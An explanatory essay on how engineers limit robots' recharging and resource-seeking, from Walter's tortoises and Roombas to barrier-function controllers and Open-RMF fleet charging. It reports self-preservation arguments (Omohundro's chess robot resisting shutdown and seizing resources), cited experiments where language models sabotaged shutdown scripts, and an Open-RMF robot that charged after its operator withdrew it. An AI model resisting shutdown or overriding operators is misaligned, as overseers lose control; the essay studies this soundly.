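# How engineers bound self-maintenance and resource-seeking in deployed robots

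## What working robots need, and why their needs bear on a debate about AI

A robot vacuum cleaner runs on a rechargeable battery, and a large home can take more than one charge to clean. When the battery runs low in the middle of a job, some models of the Roomba, made by the American company iRobot, drive back to a dock, a station where a robot connects itself to recharge or to get service. Once they have enough charge, they return and continue from where they stopped. According to iRobot's *Recharge and Resume*, a help page for owners, several models keep a map of what they have already cleaned and charge only enough to finish the current job. The expected wait for most of those models is about 85 minutes, or longer while the machine is still learning the layout of the home.

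When the vacuum leaves the room, it is seeking electricity, but it uses electricity only to clean, and the owner is the one who wants a clean floor. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) wrote in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* that a robot and its owner want as much reward as possible from the robot's work and "are indifferent to the lifespan of the robot", which they took to be a key difference between robots and animals. In their model, if a job loses value quickly enough with delay, as a rescue may, the energy needed to drive back to the charger yields more reward when used at the work site, so the best plan is to work until the battery is flat and never return.

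Battery charge is an instrumental goal for a household robot, meaning that the robot seeks it because it helps to achieve a further goal. Instrumental goals are also central to an argument about artificial intelligence, which holds that a capable agent with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and keep itself running, since both help with nearly everything else. Working robots already do some of this every day, within limits that engineers chose.

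Working robots need more than electricity. Gildert's United States patent *Systems, devices, and methods for self-preservation of robotic apparatus* (2019) lists energy, computing capacity, shelter and communications among the things a robot seeks out. Four needs matter most for robots that work for months or years.

Robots most often need energy, which engineers track as the state of charge, the energy left in a battery as a share of its full capacity. They need repair less often, but it can be harder to arrange. *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021) considers nuclear disposal sites, where radioactive contamination makes it undesirable to bring a robot out for maintenance, so the robot must replace its own parts or have another robot do it. Robots also need space to move and to stop. A driverless car that cannot continue its trip safely has to find somewhere to reach its minimal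 risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Finally, robots need human help. A vacuum may need its owner to untangle a brush, and a driverless taxi may need remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries from the vehicle or suggest a route without driving it.

### From Walter's tortoises to the Roomba

Engineers have been building machines that look for their own power since the late 1940s. By December 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, England, was showing the press two wheeled "tortoises" called Elmer and Elsie. Each had a light sensor, a touch-sensitive shell and two vacuum tubes. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs the charging scheme from Walter's unpublished notes. A tortoise drove towards moderate light and veered away from bright light. As its battery ran down, its amplifiers weakened, so a lamp bright enough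 to repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled a depleted one. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A depleted tortoise would drive in towards the lamp, the charger would hold it still until the battery was full, and the lamp would then repel it again. Like modern robots, the tortoises had a return threshold, the state of charge at which a robot stops work and heads for a charger, but theirs resulted from the weakening amplifiers and did not have to be programmed.

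The scheme was sound in theory, but the popular story that the tortoises recharged themselves in the hutch describes the design more than what they did. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked, and Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left alone, would run out of energy on the way. A 1950 BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but someone had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement had a new lamp but no charger. Time-exposure photographs do show the tortoises finding their way into the hutch.

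Better evidence that a machine can get its own energy comes from the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, whose engineers built a robot that recharged from the building's wall sockets. *The Mobile Automaton* (1962), an article in the laboratory's own digest, describes how the robot felt its way along the corridor walls with a probe arm. Once its batteries had dropped to a preset level, switches on the arm detected the cover plate of the next outlet, and the robot pushed two prongs into the socket. If no current flowed, it withdrew them and looked for another outlet. It once ran for 21 hours on its own, charging about 25 times from four outlets. Garcia, in *Robots Are a Few of My Favorite Things*, a piece for the Computer History Museum, writes that the idea of recharging had a lasting influence on consumer robots.

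Those robots arrived about forty years later. Fortune's *The history of the Roomba* (2013) dates the Roomba to 2002, a year after a rival from the Swedish firm Electrolux. iRobot (2004) added self-charging with a new product line, whose vacuums returned to a "Home Base" when they had finished. Engadget's *Gadget Rewind 2004* (2014) reports that they also went back early if their two-hour battery was running down. iRobot has now sold more than 40 million robots of all kinds, by its own count in *History*.

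### The claim of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

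Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes the example that made the argument famous, a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low by its only measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost every goal, including chess, so the robot will also try to get more of them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

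Omohundro draws on economics to explain why we should expect a real machine to be so single-minded. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without gaining anything it values. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults, and if it removed them all, it would behave like an agent that maximises a consistent measure of value.

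A robot can protect itself without anyone intending it to. In an example on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, the chess robot blocks attempts to unplug it even though its programmer built in no self-protection. The Roomba, by contrast, goes to its dock because its makers designed it to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave the idea its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The reason for self-preservation applies only to an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", because otherwise being around later would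 not help the agent achieve it.

Bostrom also objected to the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, and no one would say they have a drive to do it. Saying that a robot vacuum has a drive to return to its dock could mislead in the same way.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of convergence often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

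The weakest claim is that a resource is *useful* for most goals. For a goal G and a resource R, this means that P(G | R) > P(G | no R) for most choices of G and in most situations: the agent is more likely to achieve G with R than without it. Battery charge is a clear example, since a mobile robot with a flat battery can do none of its tasks. The claim would hold even if no agent ever acted on it. It also doesn't specify how much of the resource is useful. For example, a robot vacuum with one small bedroom left to clean gains nothing from the second half of a full charge.

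An agent will *pursue* a useful resource only if it recognises the use, which Bostrom expects to become more likely as intelligence rises, and has some way of getting the resource. The benefit must also fall within the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions, and must outweigh the drawbacks of getting the resource. Bostrom allows that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or with rivals of similar power, may often find that gathering more is not worthwhile. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically versions of the claim that agents will pursue resources, and several philosophers have attacked the results. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim but doubts how much it predicts about an agent whose goals are unknown.

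The claim that causes alarm is that an agent will pursue resources *without limit, or against its operators*, the people or companies with authority to direct and stop the robot. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using extra resources to recount them, as long as recounting sacrificed nothing that mattered to it and no other action had a higher expected value. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro describes ways a system might get resources from others, ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to murder.

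Even this last claim has two parts, and either can be true without the other. A robot might hoard charge with its owner's full approval, while another might seek few resources and still resist being switched off until it had finished one small job.

A robot vacuum that returns to its dock to recharge shows that resources are useful for completing a task. People disagree about whether this example tells us anything about agents that seek resources without being designed to, let alone agents that seek them without limit. The dispute has become more practical since researchers began testing language models for the same tendencies. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged the scripts meant to shut them down. To judge what robots can contribute to the debate, we need to know what limits their self-maintenance and resource-seeking.

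### Five places to put a bound

Engineers can limit a robot's self-maintenance at five points in its design, and the following sections take these in turn.

One limit is on when the robot seeks resources. For energy, engineers set this limit with a return threshold, and Wawerla and Vaughan describe a fixed threshold as the standard approach in both commercial and research robots. If the threshold is too low, the robot runs out of energy on the way to the charger, and if it is too high, the robot spends too much time travelling there and back. Engineers usually add a reserve of energy that the robot does not plan to use, to cover errors and delays. They can also limit when the robot stops charging, as in models that take on only enough energy for the current job.

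Engineers can also bound resource-seeking by *ranking it against the task*. Walter's tortoises had a ranking wired in. When the shell touched an obstacle, the amplifiers turned into an oscillator and could no longer respond to light, so getting free always came before reaching the lamp. In a modern controller, the engineer might let the robot weigh a lower battery against the value of more work, or might impose a hard constraint, a condition the controller must always meet even if the task goes unfinished. One tool for this is a control barrier function, a formula for how far a system is from breaking a hard constraint, which the controller uses to limit the system's actions so that it never does.

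*What the robot can take* depends on its action set, which is everything its planner can choose to do. The Johns Hopkins robot could draw on any live socket at the right height, regardless of who paid for the electricity. A Roomba charges at its own dock, and in 2004 iRobot sold it with a "Virtual Wall", a unit that kept it out of areas the owner had placed off limits. The chess robot has a far larger action set, which includes breaking into other computers. Omohundro doubts that barriers would hold such a system for long, since a capable one would treat them as "problems to solve". His concern applies to actions the system can reach by some route, because a planner cannot choose an action it has no route to, however useful that action would be.

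When several robots share a charger, someone has to decide who allocates it. According to notes from Walter's institute, the tortoises Elmer and Elsie "jostled for entrance" when the lamp in their single hutch came on. Holland is suspicious of the story, because the tortoises were carrying candles for the camera and were probably chasing those as well. Warehouse operators give this job to a fleet manager, the central software that assigns tasks, routes and chargers to many robots, so a robot with a low battery may have to wait while another charges.

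Finally, engineers can bound a robot's behavior by deciding who can interrupt it, including while it is charging, under repair or on its way to either. Walter's tortoises had a lever at the back. On that kind of machine, the switch cuts the power directly, so it works whatever the controller is doing, provided that none of the robot's available actions let it get at the switch.

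## How a single robot decides when to stop work and recharge

A robot that recharges itself repeatedly estimates its state of charge and keeps working if the estimate is above its return threshold. Otherwise, it finishes or suspends its task, travels to the dock, lines itself up, confirms electrical contact, charges, and goes back to work. Much of the engineering goes into choosing the charge at which the robot leaves its work and the charge at which it leaves the dock.

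### Setting the return threshold

A robot can't directly measure the energy left in its battery, so it has to infer it. *Recharge docking system for mobile robot* (George, DiPietro and colleagues, 1988), a United States patent assigned to Denning Mobile Robotics, describes a security robot that used voltage, which falls as a battery drains. The robot could patrol a building for twelve hours or more on three 12-volt batteries. When the voltage fell to the higher of two thresholds, for example 11.1 volts, the robot warned a human operator and continued its patrol. At the lower threshold, it went to the nearest charging station. The operator could also send it there earlier, or order it back on patrol.

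Voltage is a rough gauge of the charge left in a battery. It sags when the motors work hard, as on a ramp, and recovers when they rest, so a reading can cross a threshold and come back within seconds. A robot can instead count the electric charge that flows into and out of the battery, though small errors in the count build up over time. Cohen, Ozick and colleagues (2018) mention both this kind of counting and a simple timer in *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, one of a family of patents that iRobot began filing in 2004. With any of these methods, the threshold for recharging has to leave room for a wrong estimate.

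Suppose an engineer is choosing the recharge threshold for a robot with a 50 watt-hour (Wh) battery. The robot draws 25 watts while driving at 0.5 metres a second, and it works in a building where it may be up to 90 metres from its dock.

| Item | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | 90 m at 0.5 m/s takes 3 minutes at 25 W | 1.25 Wh |
| Docking | three one-minute attempts at 25 W | 1.25 Wh |
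| Both, with a safety factor | 2.5 Wh × 1.2 | 3 Wh |
| Reserve | fixed | 5 Wh |
| Return threshold | 3 Wh + 5 Wh | 8 Wh, or 16% of capacity |

Thick carpet or a worn motor makes the robot use more energy per metre, so the allowance for such problems should grow with the length of the trip, as it does with the safety factor of 1.2. The reserve covers delays that don't depend on distance, such as a closed door that can hold the robot up for ten minutes. At 25 watts, the 5 Wh reserve lasts 12 minutes, or 360 metres of extra driving.

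In this example the reserve makes up most of the threshold, so moving the dock to double the longest trip to 180 metres would raise the threshold only from 16% to 19%. Battery ageing matters about as much. After a few years the same battery might hold 40 Wh when full, and 16% of that is 6.4 Wh, which no longer covers the trip and the full reserve. The robot would then need a threshold of 20%, so fixing the threshold in watt-hours is safer than fixing it as a percentage.

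### From leaving work to drawing current

When its voltage fell too low, the Denning robot first finished the leg it was on, because it planned its routes between fixed points called nodes. An engineer who lets a robot finish something before recharging has to add the energy this takes to the budget. If the 50 Wh robot might need two more minutes to put down what it is carrying, that takes another 0.83 Wh, or 1 Wh with the safety factor, and the threshold becomes 18%. In the iRobot patent, the vacuum stops cleaning while it looks for the dock. In some versions, it also cuts its energy use when its charge falls below the lower of two levels.

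The Denning robot calculated the shortest route to its charging station through its network of nodes. George and colleagues presented this as an advance on robots that homed in on a beacon at the station, because those robots could return only if they were in sight of the beacon when the battery ran low.

The last metre or two is harder than the rest of the journey because a robot that is a few centimetres off may miss the charging contacts. The Denning robot stopped at an entry node outside the charging booth and corrected its position by measuring the angle up to a beacon on a wall. If the booth's own beacon was off to one side, the robot turned to face it and corrected its position again. The software then switched off obstacle avoidance and drove the robot into the booth by dead reckoning, working out its position from the distance and direction travelled. The patent doesn't explain why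 obstacle avoidance was switched off, but the booth's walls would presumably have counted as obstacles. The engineers relaxed this safety function only for the final approach, so that the robot could reach power.

iRobot's dock sends out two signals, one from the left and one from the right. The vacuum slows down when it detects them and steers so that the left signal stays on its left and the right signal on its right, which brings it in along the middle.

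A robot can reach its dock without connecting to the charger, so both designs check the connection. When a robot entered the Denning booth, it tripped a switch, and a motor extended an arm with spring-loaded brushes towards two metal bands on the robot's body. The charger turned on only when the brushes touched the robot and a second switch, on the arm, closed. iRobot's dock first applies a current too weak to charge anything, then supplies the full charging current if it detects a robot on the terminals. If the check fails, the robot can back off and try again, which is why the budget above allows for three attempts. Newer controllers can also fail to dock, as a language model controlling a robot vacuum did while the battery ran down.

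Cohen and colleagues also describe how the vacuum avoids the dock while its energy is above the set level. When it detects the dock's signals, it steers away so that it doesn't knock the dock out of place. Walter intended his lamp to affect his tortoises in much the same way.

### Why the resume level is much higher than the return level

Suppose the 50 Wh robot left its dock at 17% charge, just above the return threshold. It would have half a watt-hour to use before it had to return, enough for 72 seconds of driving. At 20% it would have almost five minutes, but if its work was 90 metres away, it would spend three of them getting there. At 90% it could drive out and work for about 86 minutes before heading back. Each return trip takes about the same time however long the robot has worked, so it gets more done by making fewer trips with more charge. The gap between the departure and return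 levels also protects against noisy readings. If the two levels were nearly the same, a small error in the charge estimate could send the robot back and forth.

In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) simulated a robot exploring an area, with and without a rule that it stay at a charging area until its battery was full. They added up how far its movements departed from the ones its task called for. Without the rule, the robot went to charge more often and the total departure was larger. Their second reason for charging fully is that it lengthens the life of the kinds of battery that robots use.

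Robots do not always need a full charge before returning to work. The Denning robot, whose patrols had no natural end, waited until the charging current had dropped to a trickle, the sign of a full battery. A cleaning job does end, so some Roombas can charge just enough to finish it. Suppose the 50 Wh robot has half an hour of work left, 90 metres away. It needs 12.5 Wh for the work, 1.25 Wh to get there, and 8 Wh left when it turns back. The total is 21.75 Wh, so it can leave the charger at 43.5% charge.

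### Ranking charging above work

The robot's software also has to decide between charging and working when both are possible. Programmers often handle this with a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the software checks from the top many times a second. At a branch called a fallback, it tries the options in order and takes the first one that applies. A simple tree for the 50 Wh robot might have three:

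1. If an operator has ordered a stop, halt.
2. If the charge is below 16%, or the robot has begun charging and is still below 90%, go to the dock and charge.
3. Otherwise, work.

Because the software starts again from the top each time, the second option interrupts the third as soon as the charge falls below 16%, and the code for the work doesn't need to check the battery. The 90% clause sets the charge at which the robot resumes work. Without it, the second option would stop applying when the charge got back to 16%, and the robot would leave the charger.

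The tree ranks charging above work without putting a value on either. At 15% charge, the robot goes to recharge however dirty the floor is. At 40%, a robot that has work to do and has not begun charging keeps working, even if the dock is free and close by. An engineer who wanted a more flexible robot could have it weigh charging against work, but would then have to decide how much cleaning a watt-hour is worth.

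### A threshold that moves with the robot

A return threshold of 16% suits a robot 90 metres from its dock. For a robot 10 metres away, the same calculation gives 6.7 Wh, or about 13%, so a fixed 16% threshold sends it back about three minutes earlier than necessary. More working time is lost in a larger building, but lowering the threshold to avoid this will strand the robots furthest from the dock.

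Instead, the controller can keep recalculating the requirement as the robot moves. The tool for this is the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the method, apply to walking robots, cars and batteries. For a battery, the function is:

h = E − E_reserve − c

E is the energy in the battery, E_reserve is the energy held in reserve, and c is the energy the robot needs to reach the dock from where it is now. So h is the energy the robot can still use freely. The hard constraint is that h never falls below zero.

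If the controller waited for h to reach zero before acting, it might act too late. It therefore limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it gets smaller, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. If h starts above zero and always satisfies this rule, then after t seconds it is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If an error pushes h slightly below zero, the right side becomes positive and h has to rise.

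Many motor commands will usually satisfy the rule, so the controller picks the one closest to the task command, u_task. It chooses the command u that minimises the squared difference ‖u − u_task‖² among those that obey the rule.

The 50 Wh robot shows what this does in practice. At 25 watts and 0.5 metres a second, each metre costs 50 joules (J). The reserve of 5 Wh is 18,000 J, and the three docking attempts cost 4,500 J. If the robot is d metres from the dock, then:

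h = E − 18,000 − (4,500 + 50d)

The battery loses 25 J every second, and each metre the robot moves away adds 50 J to the cost of getting back. If v is its speed away from the dock, h changes at a rate of −25 − 50v. Let γ be 0.01 per second. The rule then becomes a limit on v:

v ≤ (0.01h − 25) / 50

Suppose the task requires the robot to move away from the dock at 0.3 metres a second and sideways at 0.4, for a total speed of 0.5, its maximum.

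| Energy to spare (h) | Limit on movement away from the dock | Command the controller sends |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 J or more | 0.3 m/s or more | 0.3 m/s away, 0.4 m/s sideways (unchanged) |
| 2,500 J | none allowed | 0.4 m/s sideways |
| 1,000 J | must approach at 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s towards the dock, 0.4 m/s sideways |
| 0 J | must approach at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s straight towards the dock |

The robot's path bends gradually towards the dock as its energy runs down, and for most of that time the robot carries on with any part of the task that doesn't take it further away. Once it arrives, a docking routine takes over and can use the 4,500 J for its three attempts.

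The last row leaves no margin. The robot uses 25 J a second and moves half a metre closer to home, which reduces the energy it needs for the rest of the trip by exactly 25 J, so h stays at zero. If the motors drew 26 watts, h would fall below zero, and no command could prevent it. The reserve would easily cover the shortfall on a trip of this length, but the guarantee would no longer hold. With the safety factor of 1.2, the engineer allows 60 J per metre instead of 50, so the robot can draw up to 30 watts on the way home and still satisfy the rule.

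Ames and colleagues add a second condition, E_max − E ≥ 0, which keeps the battery from overcharging. The controller must then keep the robot's energy between a lower and an upper limit.

### Six robots that never ran flat

Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, tested the method on six small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers run experiments by uploading code over the internet. The robots had to spread out and monitor a rectangular floor, each covering the part nearest to it, while two more robots wandered around as obstacles. Each of the six had its own charging station along one edge of the floor, so the test did not include the waits for a charger that warehouse robots may face.

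The controller had to improve the coverage of the floor, avoid collisions, and meet the energy requirement by keeping h above zero. Sometimes no command could do all three at once, so Notomista and Egerstedt added slack to the coverage requirement, which let the robot fall short of it at a penalty. They allowed no slack in the energy and collision requirements. They describe the result as "trading task execution for survivability".

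The researchers also chose an unusual default, in which a robot that has met its constraints stays where it is. In the worked example, the controller follows a command from the task as closely as it can. This experiment had no such command, so the controller minimised the robots' movement and treated the task as one more constraint. The researchers describe the robots as "programmed to do nothing, subject to task and survivability constraints".

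All six robots stayed above the minimum energy level, and each charged twice. Experiments at the Robotarium have a time limit, so Notomista and Egerstedt used simulated batteries that ran down quickly. The experiment is good evidence that the controller can balance the three demands, but because the simulated batteries behaved exactly as programmed, it is weak evidence about what happens when a battery behaves unexpectedly.

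Notomista and Egerstedt's 2019 work on persistent tasks partly fills that gap. Seven robots covered a floor of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, charged at real wireless stations, and kept their measured battery levels between the lower and upper limits. They covered the floor less well while some of them were charging than they would have with unlimited energy. To be safe, the researchers designed the controller on the assumption that a battery away from a charger always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power.

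Assuming that the drain is the same however the robot moves made the mathematics harder. The command to the motors then has no immediate effect on the rate at which the energy changes, so a rule about that rate gives the controller nothing to adjust. But the command does affect where the robot will be a moment later, and so whether it will be charging. They therefore defined a second function, equal to the rate of change of the first plus a multiple of the first, and applied the rule to it.

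### Finding the way back in an unknown building

A robot on an open floor can drive straight to its charger. Inside a building, walls may block the direct path, so a dock 10 metres away in a straight line may be 60 metres away by the corridor. A robot that is exploring may also have no map.

*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) extends the method to this case. The robot builds a map as it moves, and a path planner regularly updates a route back to the charger through the mapped area. The energy needed to return is the length of that route times the energy used per metre, which is the robot's power draw at its return speed divided by that speed. For the 50 Wh robot, the energy per metre is 25 W / 0.5 m/s, or 50 J per metre, as before.

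If a new route is longer than the old one, h drops suddenly, so the controller accepts a new route only if the remaining energy covers it. Otherwise it keeps the old route and extends it to the robot's current position. When the robot has to go back, the controller fixes the route and moves a target point along it towards the charger, at a pace that depends on the remaining energy. The robot has to stay within a set distance of that point.

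Simulations compared the new method with fixed return thresholds of 30%, 50% and 60%, in mazes 30 metres square, with an energy budget of 12,000 J. When the robots returned at 0.5 metres a second, those using the 50% and 60% thresholds never exceeded the budget, but robots using the new method explored 5% more of the maze than those using the 50% threshold and 20% more than those using the 60% threshold. Robots using the 30% threshold explored more than those using the new method, but often exceeded the budget. At 0.1 metres a second, robots using the 30% threshold again explored more, a median of 268 square metres against 204, but robots using the fixed thresholds exceeded the budget in most runs.

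Speed makes such a difference because the robot's equipment draws 20 watts at any speed. By the power formula that Fouad and colleagues fitted to a real rover, the robot uses about 88 J per metre at the higher speed and about 247 J at the lower one. Thirty per cent of the energy budget therefore takes it 41 metres at the higher speed and 15 at the lower. Because 15 metres is often too short to get out of a maze, no single percentage is right for both speeds.

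The robots that used the new method arrived with their energy budget almost exactly used up. This is efficient but leaves no room for error, so an engineer would have to set the budget below what the battery actually holds. In a set of corridors, a real rover also used up its 7,000 J budget by the time it got back, then went through a simulated battery swap.

The guarantee holds only if obstacles don't move and the charger is free and working when the robot arrives. If someone closes a door behind the robot, the planned route home is blocked, and the robot has already spent the energy it would need for a longer one.

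Another assumption is that the engineer knows how much power the robot draws. Fouad and colleagues worked out what happens if it draws more than expected. The target point moves home faster, and the robot speeds up to follow it. Up to a certain speed this helps, because the robot spends less time running its equipment and so uses less energy per metre. Above that speed, driving faster uses more energy than it saves, and no speed is enough to get the robot home on its remaining charge. If the planned return speed is already the one that uses the least energy per metre, the robot has no tolerance for drawing extra power. The engineer can create some tolerance by planning a slower return, which uses more energy per metre and so sends the robot home earlier.

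### Energy as a constraint and energy as an objective

In all these designs, staying charged comes before the task. If h reaches zero a minute before the robot would finish its job, the robot leaves the job unfinished. Wawerla and Vaughan's model of urgent work could have the robot finish first, because it counted only the value of the work, whereas Notomista and Egerstedt wanted robots to stay in the field for a long time in conditions that nobody could model precisely in advance.

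These robots put a narrow form of self-preservation above their assigned task. The constraint covers only running out of energy. It doesn't make a robot avoid being switched off, since h doesn't fall when the power is off. However, the controller adjusts any command that reaches it, including one from a person with a joystick. If that person tells the robot to stay put while h is close to zero, the robot will drive to its dock anyway. A stop button avoids this only if it bypasses the controller.

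Under the constraint, energy beyond what the robot needs also has no effect on its behaviour. In the worked example, the controller gives the same command to a robot with 4,000 J to spare as to one with 100,000 J to spare. Extra energy changes the command only near the limit. At 2,500 J, the robot can't move away from the dock, but another 100 J would let it do so at 0.02 metres a second.

Suppose energy were instead part of the robot's objective, so that it maximised the value of its work plus a fixed amount for every joule in its battery, however full the battery already was. The robot would sit on its dock all day if that amount were too high, and run flat if it were too low. Notomista and Egerstedt raise the second problem with earlier methods that weigh energy against the task, which need careful tuning to keep robots from giving up their survival for a short-term reward. A robot with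 this objective would stop charging only because its battery was full. If it could also pick up a second battery or use someone else's charger, the same objective would favour doing so.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a constraint alone does not ensure that a robot charges fully. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* points out that the robots cannot plan when to charge, because their controller considers only the present moment. With only the constraint, they may leave the charger before their batteries are full and soon have to return. To prevent this, Notomista and Egerstedt added an objective that drives the battery towards its upper limit and carries much more weight once a robot has started charging.

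Part of the reason the robot does not seek extra energy is therefore its short planning horizon. Under the same constraint, a robot that planned a day ahead would benefit from charging beyond the minimum, because this would save trips later. The extra amount would depend on the work ahead. If the robot had only the half-hour job from the earlier example to do, and its estimates were reliable, it would benefit from charging to 43.5% but no further.

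## How warehouse fleets share chargers

A robot with its own dock can use its battery level and position to decide when to charge. When 100 robots share 15 chargers, the right time for one robot to leave its work also depends on how many others are about to do the same. Warehouse operators therefore give some or all of the decision to fleet management software, which tracks the charge, position and workload of every robot.

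Companies differ in how much control over charging they give to central software. Amazon's Proteus, a low robot that carries carts of packages to the loading area, gets its tasks from a central system, but about every two hours it finds the nearest dock itself and charges for about 15 minutes. OTTO Motors, which makes mobile robots for moving heavy loads, gives its fleet management software more control. The software identifies when a robot is between jobs and sends it to charge for a few minutes.

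### A planner that predicts the battery

Open-RMF is an open-source system for coordinating several robot fleets in one building. Its developers answer users' questions on a public forum, and the threads cover both its design and its faults.

According to OSRF's handbook page *Tasks in RMF*, a central dispatcher announces each new task to the "fleet adapters", programs that each manage one fleet. Any adapter whose fleet can do the task bids on its robots' behalf by replying with a cost, and the dispatcher chooses a bid, for example by lowest cost or earliest finish. A developer explained to tonydangct (2023), in *How to use recharge_threshold?*, that the adapter adds the new task to those already waiting for its robots and looks for the assignment that finishes them all soonest.

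Another user, RDaneelOlivav (2022), learned how the planner accounts for battery charge in *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?*. The planner predicts how much charge a robot will have left after a task. If the prediction falls below a level called the recharge threshold, the planner checks whether the robot would have enough charge if it recharged first. If so, it inserts a recharge task before the original task. If not, it discards that sequence and tries another.

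ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, lists a default threshold of 20% and a default charging target of 100%. With those settings, the planner would treat a robot at 45% as follows:

| Proposed task | Predicted charge afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, which uses 15% | 30% | Do A |
| B, straight after A, which also uses 15% | 15% | Recharge, then do B and finish at 85% |
| C, which uses 85% | 15%, even from a full battery | Discard any sequence that gives this robot C |

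The recharge threshold works much like the reserve in the previous section, since no plan relies on the energy below it. A robot leaves for the dock at a higher charge, which depends on its work.

A second check covers idle robots. At regular intervals, the software estimates how much charge each one would use to reach its charger. If the charge left on arrival would be less than the threshold times a safety factor of 1.2, the robot goes to charge. With a 20% threshold, an idle robot leaves when it would arrive with less than 24%.

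The safety factor applies only to idle robots. In *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks*, alex-roba reports giving each robot a new short task as soon as it finished the last, so the robots were never idle and the second check never ran. The chargers were far from the work, and by the time the planner inserted a recharge task, a robot's battery was often so low that the trip was risky or impossible.

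Suppose a robot finishes a task with 27% charge and needs 5% to reach its charger, so the software predicts it will arrive with 22%. If the robot is idle, the software sends it to charge because 22% is below the 24% threshold. If another short task comes immediately, the threshold is 20% instead, and the robot may carry on. For the 50 watt-hour robot in the previous section, the four-point difference between the thresholds is 2 watt-hours, enough to drive 144 metres.

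A developer agreed that the software should check the safety margin before each new task and opened a ticket for the change in December 2024. ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* (2025) lists no such check up to version 2.10.1, released in May 2025.

A more direct remedy would be to interrupt the task, as the barrier function does for a single robot. The same developer ruled this out for the current version of Open-RMF because a robot carrying a load may be unable to dock. Some users have tried splitting a delivery into several smaller tasks. The developer warned one of them, cwrx777 (2024), in *Automatic charging behaviour*, that the software might then send a robot to charge with the cart still on top of it. Open-RMF treats a robot as free to do anything once a task ends, so it can safely insert a recharge only then.

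A user in the thread *Rmf would never trigger dock() to charge a robot* found that robots already below the charging threshold when the system started neither docked nor received tasks. They sat idle until somebody sent them to the charger by hand.

### A robot that charged after its operator withdrew it

In another case, the software sent a robot to charge when its operator wanted it to stay still. In *Auto-recharge task dispatched to decommissioned robot with `idle_behavior=false`*, Akio-Ki describes withdrawing a robot from service in Open-RMF's office demonstration, with settings that ruled out new tasks and idle behaviour, and cancelling its current task. The robot's charge was below the 50% threshold Akio-Ki had set, and it drove to the charger anyway.

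A developer found that Open-RMF could send a robot to charge even after an operator had taken it out of service, because the code triggered emergency charging before checking the robot's service status. Emergency charging had a practical purpose, since operators had raised the problem of robots running too low to get back and having to be charged by hand. But a robot that a technician is repairing needs to stay where it is, and Open-RMF had no command to stop all of a robot's movement. The developers changed the code to fix the problem. One of them later suggested a separate switch for emergency charging, so that an operator could take a robot out of service and still let it recharge when its battery ran low.

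Akio-Ki asked whether the software was designed to treat emergency charging differently to keep the battery from running flat, and the developer replied that it probably was. The safeguard therefore took priority over the operator's instruction, which the developer conceded might not be ideal for a robot under repair.

### Deciding which robot gets which charger

The planner can predict when a robot will need a charger, but not whether one will be free. The Open-RMF handbook avoids this problem by assuming that each robot has its own charger. For fleets with fewer chargers than robots, the developers added a timetable, as one of them explained in *Dynamic Charging*, a thread started by DDDWY (2024). For example, the operator might assign a charger to robot A from midnight until 00:50 and to robot B from 01:00, leaving ten minutes for them to swap.

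The software did not check that the charger was empty before sending the next robot, so the operator had to prevent clashes. Another user in the thread, who had set no timetable, reported that two robots near the same charger both chose it, although other chargers were available.

Open-RMF's developers added a system for managing parking spots in November 2024. In the conference talk *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets*, Chakravarty explains how it handles chargers. A robot's fleet adapter sends a list of acceptable chargers to a "reservation node". If one is free, the node assigns it. If not, the node queues the request for each charger on the list and sends the robot to a parking spot. When one of those chargers becomes free, the robot goes to it and the node deletes the robot's other requests.

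The operator has to switch on the charger-sharing system, and the building needs at least as many parking spots as robots. Robots charge in the order they join the queue, so a robot with 22% battery has to wait if it joins behind one with 60%.

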